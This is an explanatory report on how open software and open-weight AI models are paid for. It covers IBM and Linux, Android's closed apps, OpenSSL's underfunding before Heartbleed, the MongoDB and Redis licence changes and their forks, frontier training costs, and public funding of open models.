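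This makes IBM's spending on advertising and training look less wasteful. Dan Kusnetzky, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told Vaughan-Nichols that large companies usually choose their database and applications first and their operating system last. The firms that packaged Linux often had no relationship with the makers of those applications, so customers might never consider Linux. IBM could get customers to consider it by putting its own database and middleware on it. Eric Raymond also thought IBM's support persuaded cautious companies to take Linux seriously sooner.

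### Android: a free system with closed apps

Google used similar reasoning with phones, but it owned the free product. Google bought the start-up Android Inc. on 11 July 2005, according to Android Authority (2025). Its founders had first planned an operating system for digital cameras and turned to phones when they could not find investors.

Google did not disclose what it paid for Android. Fortune's *100 million Android fans can't be wrong* (2011) estimates the price at $50 million and reports that Google then took almost three years to get Android to market. The purchase was a large part of the $130 million Google spent on acquisitions in 2005, and the executive in charge of acquisitions later called it the company's "best deal ever", according to VentureBeat's *Google exec*. The $50 million does not include later development costs, which were probably much higher.

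Google released Android under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It makes money from the advertising it sells next to search results on Android phones and from purchases of apps through its store. Suppose Google earns $10 a year more from a phone that uses its search engine than from one that uses a competitor's. On 100 million phones, that would be $1 billion a year, or 20 times what Google is estimated to have paid for Android.

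Google also had a defensive reason to want its own phone operating system. The company that controls a phone's operating system can decide which search engine the phone's users see first. If another company had controlled the system on most phones, it could have charged Google heavily for that position or given it to a competitor. Android reduced this risk, even on phones where people would have used Google anyway.

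Free code alone would not have guaranteed Google this income, since a manufacturer can take Android and install a different search engine. Google kept control by not releasing the code for its app store, its search app and Google Play Services, a set of background programs that many apps need to work. Holwerda (2026), in *Google takes next big leap in killing AOSP*, writes that Google has moved more and more of Android into closed components like these over the years. (AOSP is the Android Open Source Project, through which Google publishes the code.) Holwerda, a harsh critic of Google, considers the open part alone unusable for 99% of smartphone users.

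In 2018 the European Commission objected to Google agreements that required the promotion of Google Search and Chrome on Android devices. According to SCL's *CJEU upholds Google's €4.1 billion fine in competition law case* (2026), Google tied some of the conditions to access to its closed apps. A manufacturer could use the operating system for free, but had to accept Google's terms to offer the apps its customers expected.

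The European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, which a lower court cut to €4.125 billion (Willkie, *CJEU upholds European Commission's €4.1 billion fine on Google for anticompetitive practices*, 2026). Google appealed again and lost on 2 July 2026, when the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that Google had abused its dominant position. The case is good evidence that Google made money from Android by combining a free system with closed apps, and that courts may limit how a company does this. The fine does not measure how much Google profited.

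### How much openness a company can take back

Critics object that this kind of openness is partial and that the company can withdraw it once it no longer needs outside support. Android is a good test because Google has changed how it publishes the code several times since 2025.

Google used to develop a few parts of Android in public, including the software for Bluetooth and for installing updates. In March 2025 it moved all the work to internal copies of the code (Holwerda, 2025, *Google moves all Android development behind closed doors*). In June it published the source code for Android 16 without the files that adapt the system to its own Pixel phones. *Rumour* (Holwerda, 2025) quotes developers of CalyxOS, an alternative version of Android, who said this seriously disrupted their work.

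The biggest change came in 2026, when Google began publishing code through the Android Open Source Project only in the second and fourth quarters of the year. It had previously published the code for nearly every new version, typically within days of sending it to Pixel phones, according to Android Authority (2026).

The new schedule creates long gaps between full releases of Android's code. In December 2026 Google published its first full set since June. *Google releases Android 17 QPR2 source code* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it included features that Pixel owners had received in a September update, and that the next full release should come in the second quarter of 2027. The developers of GrapheneOS, another alternative version of Android, accused Google of withholding security fixes as well as features.

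Google says that fewer releases make Android more stable for everyone who builds on it. According to Slashdot's *Google Will Now Only Release Android Source Code Twice a Year*, a spokesperson said the company remained committed to the open-source project and would still publish security patches every month. The 2025 change also has a plausible practical reason, since Google had to repeatedly merge its public and internal copies of the code, which caused problems.

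Google has so far made Android less open but has not closed it. Nobody has lost the right to use code Google has already published, because the Apache licence does not allow Google to take it back. GrapheneOS had finished moving to the latest version by early December, although its developers had to work out some changes to the Pixel's drivers without Google's code. But the licence does not oblige Google to publish the next version, and the right to keep using an old one quickly loses value as new apps, devices and security problems appear.

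These changes fit the prediction that a company will do less for outsiders once it has won the position it wanted. In Android's early years, Google had to persuade manufacturers to adopt an unknown system, and openness was one way to do it. A dominant company has less need to persuade anyone. The timing is only weak evidence, though, because Google was dominant for years before it made the changes, and its technical reasons for them may be genuine.

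IBM could not have done the same to Linux. It was one of many contributors, and the others could have continued without it. The licence of the Linux kernel, the core of the system, also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to make its source code available. This applies to Google too, because Android is built on that kernel.

Even so, the requirement leaves room for delay. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google is making it harder to build custom ROMs for Pixel phones* that developers who want the kernel code for Pixel phones now have to fill in a form and wait, sometimes for weeks, for a link to the files. Openness is therefore more secure when several companies can continue the work than when it depends on the owner's promise or on the licence alone.

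If developers stopped releasing model weights, users would have less to fall back on than Android's users would if Google stopped publishing its source code. Programmers can keep repairing and extending the last published version of Android, but a substantially better model would probably need a large new training run.

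## OpenSSL and MongoDB: where private supply fell short

IBM and Google could afford to give software away because each earned money from something else and kept much of it. The makers of the encryption program OpenSSL had very little income of this kind, although many of the world's largest companies used their work. The database company MongoDB had something to sell, but cloud companies could sell it too.

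### OpenSSL before Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library that programmers build into other programs to encrypt messages between users and servers. Fortune 1000 companies relied on it for their core business, according to WFIT's *Who Should Pay to Keep the Internet's Locks Secure?* (2014). In April 2014 they learned of Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in the code for about two years. ADTmag's *Learning from Heartbleed* (2014) explains that the flaw could reveal up to 64 kilobytes of a machine's memory to another machine connected to it.

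Steve Marquess, the president of the OpenSSL Software Foundation, wrote that month in a post reproduced by Zeus News that the foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations and had never taken in more than $1 million a year in total. Only one member of the team, the mathematician Stephen Henson, had no other job. According to a CNN report reposted on BreachExchange, the whole team's labour amounted to perhaps two full-time workers.

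In the week after the news broke, about 200 people sent donations, most of them $5 or $10. The total came to around $9,000. At the foundation's consulting rate of $250 an hour, that would buy 36 hours of work.

Most of the foundation's income came from contracts, nearly all for something a particular customer wanted, such as a new feature or a version for unusual equipment. US defence agencies paid to have OpenSSL certified for government use, which Marquess thought did nothing to improve the code. Hardly anyone paid for code review, security work or managing new releases.

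The foundation also had about $100,000 in signed contracts that nobody had time to carry out. The developers put their day jobs, their families and OpenSSL itself first, so more contracts of the same kind would not have helped much. The project needed to pay steady salaries so developers could leave their other jobs, and Marquess wanted at least six working full-time.

Better funding might not have prevented Heartbleed. The programmer who wrote the faulty code had also co-written the specification for that feature, and the OpenSSL team had reviewed the code. Multinational companies and academic security researchers could also read it, but they missed the fault or did not report it. More paid reviewers would have improved the odds of catching it early, but nobody can say by how much.

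### Why user firms left the cost to each other

Suppose a full-time reviewer costs $240,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a disastrous flaw by three percentage points. A thousand companies use the program, and each would lose $1 million in a disaster. The reviewer is then worth

0.03 × $1,000,000 = $30,000

a year to each company and $30 million to all of them together. No company will hire the reviewer alone, because it would pay $240,000 for a benefit of $30,000. Only a company that stood to lose at least $8 million would do so.

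If a new feature is worth $50,000 to one customer and costs $20,000 to write, that customer will pay for it even if everyone else then gets it for free. This explains why OpenSSL had demand for more hours of contract work than it could supply, while code review went unfunded.

A 2014 article in ACM Queue argued that a dozen companies were enough to keep a top programmer working on one project full time. In the example, twelve companies could each pay $20,000 for a benefit worth $30,000. But a company that lets another take its place gets the same benefit without paying, which is the volunteer's dilemma again. Companies are no longer tempted to wait if each of the twelve knows that the reviewer will leave unless it pays.

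Some companies may also have failed to pay because their accounts departments do not know how to make a donation. The *ACM Queue* article suggested that developers send invoices instead, which a company could book as software licences. Marquess recommended OpenSSL's support contracts on similar grounds.

Later in April 2014 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit funded by companies, set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative to pay for neglected software. Its twelve founding companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, each pledged $100,000 a year for three years. Each company's yearly pledge was 50 times the total OpenSSL had been receiving in yearly donations. One of the first grants paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers.

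Heartbleed had shown managers how much a flaw could cost them, and the initiative let each company see whether the others were paying. But the funding was still small compared with the need. Companies pledged $1.2 million a year for several projects, and the initiative paid for two OpenSSL developers when Marquess had asked for six.

Companies also support open source by letting their employees work on it. *Company support for open source stable for 15 years now?!* (Riehle 2020) discusses a 2020 survey in which about half of contributors said their employers paid them for this work. Riehle's earlier research, using data from 2007, also found that about half of all development was done during paid working hours. He warns that the 2020 sample is biased, partly because of the projects the survey focused on. Even if the average is one half, particular programs can be severely neglected, because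 employers pay for the work they need and OpenSSL already did what most of them wanted.

Open-source software stays maintained only if a company gains more from the maintenance than it costs, or if a group of companies can make each other share the cost.

### MongoDB's licence change

A hosting provider can make money from a database it didn't write, because many customers would rather not install and maintain one themselves. MongoDB sells hosting through Atlas, but its free code allowed other companies to host the database and charge for it too.

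Suppose companies that host a database earn a total of $200 million a year before paying for development, which costs $60 million. If the maker has half of the hosting business, it earns $100 million and has $40 million left after development. If cloud companies push its share down to 20%, it earns $40 million, which is $20 million less than development costs. It breaks even at 30%. The same share-of-profit rule applied to server makers and a free operating system, but here the maker's competitors sell the same service without its development costs, so they can undercut it.

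Until October 2018, MongoDB released its database under the GNU AGPL, an open-source licence. The licence required any company that modified the program and let others use it over a network to publish its modified version. A company that hosted an unmodified copy did not have to publish anything, and it could keep its own software for backups, monitoring and administration secret.

When announcing a new licence, MongoDB (2018) complained that cloud vendors could capture all the value of a successful project while contributing little to it. The company said it had spent about $300 million on research and development over the previous decade. People had downloaded the database more than 40 million times, but MongoDB had only about 7,400 customers. One user may download a program many times, so the ratio of users to customers was lower than these figures suggest, but probably still large.

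MongoDB applied the new Server Side Public License (SSPL) to every version released from 16 October 2018, including fixes for older versions. Users could keep their existing copies under the AGPL, but new security fixes came only under the SSPL. MongoDB could make the change alone because it held the copyright. Writing for Percona, another database company, Zaitsev (2018) accepted in *Percona Statement on MongoDB Community Server License Change* that MongoDB had this right, but called the immediate start disrespectful to users.

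The important change is in Section 13 of the licence, which requires anyone who offers the database as a service to publish the source code of all the programs used to provide that service, according to MongoDB's *Server Side Public License FAQ*. This includes the software for management, monitoring, backup, storage and hosting, so that a user could run the same service from the published code. The requirement applies even if the host has not modified the database. Inside Global Tech's *Understanding MongoDB's New Copyleft Open Source License* (2018) suggests that MongoDB was responding to users who had designed their services to avoid the AGPL's requirements.

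The SSPL allows hosting, but Goodwin's *Moving Away from Open Source* (2024) points out that a host might have to disclose its own closed code and would often prefer to buy a commercial licence from MongoDB. Section 13 therefore serves mainly to charge cloud companies, while ordinary users still pay nothing. 李's *为什么说开放权重是AI创新的引擎？* (2026) compares it with the revenue limit in Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.

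MongoDB asked the Open Source Initiative to approve the SSPL. Reviewers objected that hosts could not realistically comply with section 13, and in November 2018 the company's co-founder submitted a revised version (Horowitz (2018), in *Approval*). MongoDB eventually gave up seeking approval. RedMonk blames both a flawed review process and the licence itself, because the Open Source Definition bars licences from restricting other software distributed with the program.

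### Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis

Three other companies later restricted their licences for similar reasons: Elastic, which makes the search program Elasticsearch; HashiCorp, which makes Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud systems; and Redis, which makes the database of the same name. Each change led others to launch a fork, a separately developed copy that starts from the last open-source version.

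In *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, Foster (2024) traced who wrote the code before and after these changes. She worked out each regular contributor's employer from email addresses, profiles and manual searches.

| Program | Licence change | Main authors in the year before | Fork | Early authors of the fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | February 2021 | Elastic employees, with 96% of added lines | OpenSearch, April 2021 | Amazon employees, with 80% of added lines |
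| Terraform | August 2023 | HashiCorp employees, with 93% of added lines | OpenTofu, August 2023 | 31 people at 11 organisations, none of whom had worked on Terraform |
| Redis | March 2024 | Outsiders, with 54% of separate changes | Valkey, March 2024 | 29 people at 10 companies, 18 of whom had worked on Redis |

Elastic objected that Amazon profited from Elasticsearch without collaborating as open-source norms required. Amazon responded by forking the software and paying for development itself. Seven Amazon employees wrote most of the fork's new code in its first year, and by 2023–24 Amazon had 40 regular contributors. Hosted search was evidently valuable enough for Amazon to fund the software alone, but Amazon didn't need to do so on this scale while Elastic was paying.

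OpenTofu shows that free riding continues even among people who feel strongly about a project. More than 100 companies signed a manifesto asking HashiCorp to reverse its decision, but only 11 organisations contributed regularly to the fork in its first year. Three of them, Spacelift, Env0 and Scalr, wrote about 80% of the added lines.

Redis had depended much more on outsiders. In the year before the licence change, twelve regular contributors from companies such as Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent and Ericsson made almost twice as many code changes as Redis's own employees. The employees added more lines of code, but a few very large changes inflated their total. Valkey appeared eight days after the licence change, and all twelve outsiders stopped contributing regularly to Redis. The company had promised in 2018 that Redis would keep its permissive licence.

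Elastic and Redis both later returned to open source by adding the AGPL as a licence option, Elastic in August 2024 and Redis in May 2025, but neither restored its original permissive licence. One plausible reason for returning is that the restrictions had lost much of their value. A cloud company with its own fork no longer needs the maker's permission to sell the service, while the maker still loses goodwill over the restrictions. The forks have moved further from control by one company. Amazon transferred OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation in September 2024, and the other two forks started there.

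### Effects on revenue and contributions

Investors had pressed for these licence changes, hoping for higher earnings. RedMonk's *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024) compared results at MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent, which makes software for moving data between systems. Revenue kept growing after the changes, but not noticeably faster than before. MongoDB's market value rose enormously, Elastic's rose moderately and HashiCorp's fell. None of the four was profitable at the time.

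This evidence can't settle whether the licences worked. Four companies are a small sample, and Confluent has no public accounts from before its change. The SSPL was also partly defensive, so steady growth could be a success if cloud companies would otherwise have taken a growing share of MongoDB's customers. MongoDB (2026) reported revenue of $771.8 million for the quarter to July 2026, 30% more than a year earlier, but eight years after the change, the licence is only one of many possible causes.

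The effect of a licence change on contributions depends on how many outside contributors the project already had. *Before and After the Switch* (Lumbard, Mohammad Afzali and Link, 2026) compared the year before and the year after a licence change at MongoDB, Terraform, Elastic's Kibana and Confluent's Schema Registry. Activity was mostly stable or slightly lower, and the companies' own employees did most of the work in both years. The researchers found no mass departure of core outside contributors. Elastic and HashiCorp lost few free contributions when they restricted their licences because they had never received many, whereas Redis lost more than half of its yearly changes.

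### Contributing to a project that one company controls

Company control does not always drive outsiders away. *Open at the Core* (Haese and Peukert, 2025) studies Chromium, the open-source core of Google's Chrome browser. In December 2018, Microsoft announced that it would replace its Edge browser's closed technology with Chromium. Some observers feared that the involvement of a second large company would discourage other contributors.

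Microsoft's decision to build Edge on Chromium apparently did not reduce contributions from people outside Microsoft and Google. After the new Edge came out, these contributions were about 6% higher than before the announcement. The increase is weak evidence that Microsoft attracted them, because Google's own contributions also rose by about 5%. Outsiders had been much more active in the months between the announcement and the release.

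The effect on security was larger. The number of people reporting security flaws in Edge rose by 271% relative to Firefox and Safari, probably in part because Microsoft had started paying for such reports. Google also fixed many more flaws in Chrome. Google and Microsoft each had a browser with a very large audience to protect, so each had reason to pay for finding flaws in the shared code even though the other benefited. OpenSSL had lacked users who gained this much from its maintenance.

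Google could also share Chromium without losing much business. Edge gained about 4.6 percentage points of the browser market, but its users came from smaller browsers and Microsoft's old Internet Explorer, not from Chrome. MongoDB's position was worse because a cloud company's hosted database competes directly with Atlas, MongoDB's own hosted service.

Haese and Peukert studied 13,740 open-source AI software projects, such as the machine-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow. When a new company began contributing, outsiders' monthly contributions rose by roughly 95% in projects that had company involvement from the start and 77% in the others. Activity stayed higher over the following year. But companies may tend to join projects that are already about to grow, so their arrival may not have caused the whole increase.

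These results describe what happens when a company joins a project, but an outsider also has to consider what the controlling company may do later. Haese and Peukert argue in a separate ProMarket article that publishing the code does not guarantee outsiders a say in its direction. Foster explains that a company can restrict a licence only if it controls the project's decisions and has the necessary legal rights, which contributors sometimes hand over in an agreement when they submit code. A programmer who wants her work to stay open is therefore safer with a project under a neutral foundation, or one whose copyright belongs to many people.

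The possibility of a fork like Valkey also limits how badly a company can treat its contributors, because they can leave with everything they have written so far.

Outsiders have less protection with open-weight models. Nobel and colleagues argue that nobody can confidently submit improvements to a model's weights for the developer to merge, because that would require understanding and experimenting with the training data. Users can fine-tune their own copies, but they have to update that work when the developer releases a new model. They may have to ask the developer to fix deeper flaws, much as customers of a closed model would. A developer that releases weights therefore can't count on outsiders to take over much of the upkeep.

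## What a frontier training run costs and who can pay for it

A company that releases weights has to pay for nearly all of the next model itself, so whether it can keep releasing them depends largely on the cost of training. Published figures range from under $6 million to several billion, mainly because they cover different parts of the work.

### The bill for one model

The lowest well-known figure comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released the open-weight model R1 in January 2025. R1 was about as good at mathematics and science as OpenAI's closed model o1. Taboga puts the cost of training V3, the general-purpose base model for R1, at $5.576 million. That figure excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and its experiments with design choices. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led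 to good answers. The computing for that stage cost about $294,000. Older estimates of computing costs for other companies' models are far higher: $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

Some analysts doubted DeepSeek's figures, but a rough check supports the larger one. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of a run as

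cost = operations ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice, and 3,600 converts seconds into hours. The research organisation Epoch AI lists DeepSeek's V3 training run at 3.3 × 10^24 arithmetic operations. If the chips can do 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, run at 25% of that speed and rent for $2 an hour, the run takes 3.7 million chip-hours and costs about $7.4 million. This check is not fully independent, because Epoch AI's operation count depends on what DeepSeek disclosed about the model.

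The final training run is only a small part of what a developer spends. Developers also pay for experiments, generating training data and models they never release. Denain and Wu compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, Z.ai (also called Zhipu) and MiniMax, which disclosed their computing costs when they listed shares in Hong Kong.

| Company and period | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
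|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

Estimates of the final run's share of research computing have wide margins of error. If DeepSeek's share fell within the estimated range, its research computing for V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million, excluding salaries. According to Epoch AI figures reposted by Awesome Capital (2026), computing made up 57% to 70% of all spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai in 2025.

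Individual training runs have become more expensive, though more slowly than some expected. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in 2024 that runs would cost close to $1 billion that year and up to $10 billion within the next two years. Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027. In July 2026 the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database had still cost only hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4, according to Poleg in *The price of the frontier*. The leading laboratories do not publish these costs, so the most expensive run may have cost more.

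Total spending has grown much faster than that. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this expense rose from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the 2026 money went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. If research and development took $5 billion, and final runs took 10% of that, the same share as at OpenAI in 2024, Anthropic would have spent $500 million on final runs in six months, which is consistent with Poleg's figure.

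Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The quarterly figure is more than twice the roughly $4 billion it would cost to rewrite all widely used free software, according to the estimate behind the Open Source Initiative's $8.8 trillion figure. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

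Frontier developers also have to commit much of this money years ahead, whereas an Apache programmer could stop contributing at any time and owe nothing. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic has signed computing contracts worth $630 billion and cannot cancel 70% of them by value.

### Why fine-tuned copies do not add up to a new model

Linux is also expensive to develop, but thousands of people and companies can each pay for a small piece of the work because the maintainers can merge their patches into the next version.

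Fine-tuned models do not combine this way. Training changes a very large number of parameters whose effects depend on one another, so nobody can tell which change produced which new behavior. People sometimes merge copies of the same model by averaging their parameters, but if one user's training raises a parameter from 1.0 to 1.4 and another's lowers it to 0.6, averaging returns it to 1.0 and erases both changes. The next base model also often has a different size or structure, so changes to the old parameters can't be applied to it.

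Splitting the cost is just as hard. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) points out that modern models need thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. A thousand groups that each have a thousandth of the chips would each end up with a small model.

Distributed training could change this. In a normal run, chips exchange updates constantly, which requires connections much faster than an ordinary internet link. Newer methods let each site train alone for many steps before sharing its updates. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used such a method to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on machines spread over three continents. Training on a trillion tokens of text took about 6 × 10^22 operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six per parameter per token. That is about a fiftieth of what V3 took. These methods let people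 pool distant chips, but somebody still has to pay for every chip-hour, and each contributor is tempted to leave that to the others.

Outsiders give developers other useful things. Many laboratories use the open-source software libraries PyTorch and Hugging Face's Transformers. Volunteers write Wikipedia, a standard source of training text, and the LAION project assembled open data for image models. Users also publish tests, fine-tuning methods and reports of a model's faults.

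Most of these contributions are a weak reason to release weights, because closed developers can use them as well. Tan and colleagues complain that outsiders' tools, data and techniques often end up benefiting laboratories that train closed models. A contribution raises G, the gain from openness, only if the developer would not have received it without releasing the weights. Releasing weights can even reduce the feedback a developer receives. When many companies host a model, each keeps its own record of what users asked and how they rated the answers, whereas the owner of a closed model can collect all of this information.

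Developers can learn each other's methods more easily than they can combine their models' weights. Denain and Wu write that followers learn from leaders through publications, rumours and training on a competitor's answers, among other ways. Followers should therefore need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their computing on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not. Even MiniMax's share drops to about 12% when its Hailuo models are excluded, so the evidence that followers can catch up cheaply is weak.

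### How quickly a model ages

From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, which combines many benchmarks. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is generous because the open model only had to score higher in 5% of the resampled results. The lag would be six months if the open model had to have the higher score outright. An earlier analysis found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

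The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising public scores, and that closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) similarly estimates the overall lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Open models are further behind on particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

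For a closed developer, the lag is roughly how long it can sell a given level of ability before people can download something comparable. For a developer that wants to stay near the frontier, open or closed, it shows how often a new model is needed. If a product costs F to develop and stays competitive for T months, keeping a competitive one on offer costs

F × 12 ÷ T

a year. A $100 million program that stays competitive for four years costs $25 million a year. A $100 million model that lasts four months costs $300 million a year.

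The cost of the largest training runs rose tenfold between early 2023 and mid-2026, doubling about every year. At that rate, a developer that starts with a $100 million model and replaces it every four months pays $100 million, $126 million and $159 million for its three runs in the first year, a total of $385 million. In the second year it pays about $770 million.

Developers can spend less by improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 cost 5% as much as training V3. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 about six months after K2. Epoch AI lists K2's training at 3.0 × 10^24 operations and K2.5's at 5.8 × 10^24, including the training of K2. About half of the computation behind K2.5 was therefore already done when Moonshot made K2.

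People also keep using models that are no longer among the best. In May 2025, ten months after Meta released its small Llama 3.1 8B, people were still downloading it about six million times a month. RedMonk argues that for many tasks a model only has to be good enough, and that open models reached that level during 2026. A model can therefore remain useful for years after it stops giving its maker an edge over competitors.

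Rapid ageing makes it easier to justify releasing an existing model but harder to justify paying for the next one. Suppose a closed model earns $30 million a month until a comparable free model appears, and $3 million a month afterwards. Releasing it on the first day costs its owner $27 million a month more than releasing it after the free model appears. L, the profit from staying closed, therefore falls quickly, and release soon costs very little. But the next model has to earn back its own F in an equally short time.

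### Chips as the price of using free weights

Anyone with an ordinary computer can run Apache, but Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need 20 of them just to hold the weights. At $2 an hour each, the chips would cost about $350,000 a year. The same money would buy 23 billion tokens of output at Moonshot's price of $15 per million, so self-hosting makes financial sense only for a company that uses the model very heavily.

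Model weights are nonrival, but running them takes chip time, which is rival. Tan and colleagues therefore call frontier models "impure public goods" and compare them to a library whose books are free but so numerous that readers have to hire a guide. Free weights still remove most of the developer's mark-up. Taboga notes that the cost of renting chips limits what hosts can charge for R1, since no single vendor sets the price.

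The saving can still be modest. K3's price per token was about half that of OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol, but running a standard set of tests on K3 cost $2,437, only 29% less than on Sol. K3 used about 130 million output tokens for the tests, compared with 63 million for the median model.

Chips are also scarce. The big cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026 but were still not buying enough computing power to meet demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after releasing K3 because it could not serve everyone.

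In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 people, developers named cost more often than any other obstacle to using open models, though only 27% named it. Developers with less hardware can choose a smaller model. On the Artificial Analysis index of general ability, the best model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below it. The price of any fixed level of ability has also dropped steeply. By Mozilla's count, the price of answers from a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months. This trend may not continue, since DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times in August 2026.

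### Public and non-profit funding

A government can solve the problem that OpenSSL's users could not, because it can tax everyone who benefits. France's national research centre supported BLOOM, an open model trained on a French public supercomputer. Sweden supported GPT-SW3 because ChatGPT performed poorly in Nordic languages.

In Switzerland, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in 2025, including the training data and code that companies usually withhold. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took 6.3 × 10^24 operations by the same rule of thumb. Under the assumptions used above for V3, that would cost about $14 million. A small country can evidently afford a final run on the scale of DeepSeek's. But Apertus scored well below V3 on common tests even though its training used nearly twice as many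 operations, so a public laboratory also needs the experience and experiments that make a run efficient.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, publishes the weights, data and code of its OLMo models. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced support worth $152 million over five years for Ai2's work on open models, or about $30 million a year. Anthropic spent roughly that much on computing every seven hours in the third quarter of 2026.

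Publicly funded and non-profit models have attracted fewer users than models from companies. In May 2025, Llama 3.1 8B had six million monthly downloads, while Pythia, from the non-profit EleutherAI, had 900,000 and the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 had 29,000. Downloads are a crude measure, and researchers value OLMo because it lets them study how training data shapes a model, which Llama does not.

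*If open source is to win, it must go public* argues that governments should pay to run and adapt open models as well as train them. Tan and colleagues reason that weights are of little use to people without chips, and that companies such as Meta can stop releasing models or tighten their licences at any time. They want public institutions to host models and give researchers and communities access. They cite GPS and the internet, both produced by governments, in reply to the objection that public projects are slow and that special interests may capture them.

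The argument is strongest for inference. A hosting service can start small and grow, and it can switch to whichever open model is best, so it does not have to outdo rival models every four months. Public funding for inference would also encourage companies to release weights. Tan and colleagues accept that Meta and similar companies would benefit, since cheaper inference makes applications more valuable. Inference is again a complement, with taxpayers lowering its price.

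The case for publicly funded frontier training is weaker. A government that released a leading model would pay the whole cost while people in every other country got it for free, so each government has reason to wait for another to do it. Proposals for an "Airbus for AI", in which several countries share the work, are meant to address this. Governments seem better placed to fund models that companies neglect, such as those for smaller languages, where being a year behind the frontier matters less.

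China has instead supported companies. According to RedMonk, it helps to subsidise Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, partly through an $8 billion national investment fund. The Chinese state may therefore be paying part of the cost of these companies' open weights, though nobody has published how much.

### Do companies give away models that cost billions?

Amazon's Matt Garman said he would not give away something that had cost billions to build. Companies do give away models, but most of the known costs are below that level. Z.ai and MiniMax each spent between $100 million and $250 million a year on research computing, and DeepSeek's final training run cost a few million dollars. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was among the most expensive models whose weights a company had released; its computing cost an estimated $170 million. Moonshot has not disclosed the cost of Kimi K3.

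Companies with larger budgets usually release the weights of a smaller model than their best one. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and released the closed GPT-5 two days later. By Epoch AI's estimates, training GPT-5 took about 13 times as many operations as training gpt-oss-120b, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

A developer that gives away a leading model would need a very large increase in sales of its other products to pay for it. If it keeps 40 cents of every extra dollar of sales that the free model brings in, it needs $540 million in extra sales to recover the $216 million a year that Z.ai spent on research computing, and $12.5 billion to recover the $5 billion that OpenAI spent in 2024. Very few companies have another business large enough to gain that much from a free model, but Meta has one in advertising.

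## Meta: from Llama to Muse

Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising on Facebook, Instagram and its other apps, about $160 billion in 2024. A 0.5% increase from better AI would add $800 million a year, several times the estimated $170 million of computing for Llama 3.1 405B. But Meta would get this money by using the model in its own apps, whether or not it released the weights. Advertising can therefore pay for F, the development cost, without giving Meta a reason to prefer openness. Meta's reasons for openness changed between 2017, when it released the programming tool PyTorch, and October 2026, when it opened one of its Muse models and kept a more advanced one closed.

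### PyTorch and the move to a foundation

PyTorch is a free framework for building, training and running neural networks. Meta, then called Facebook, released it two years after Google released TensorFlow, a similar framework. Meta needed such a tool anyway and did not sell developer software, so it gave up almost no income by publishing the code. Meta's employees made 71% of the changes to PyTorch up to 2024, employees of other companies made 18%, and everyone else made 11% (Yue and Nagle, *Igniting Innovation*, 2025).

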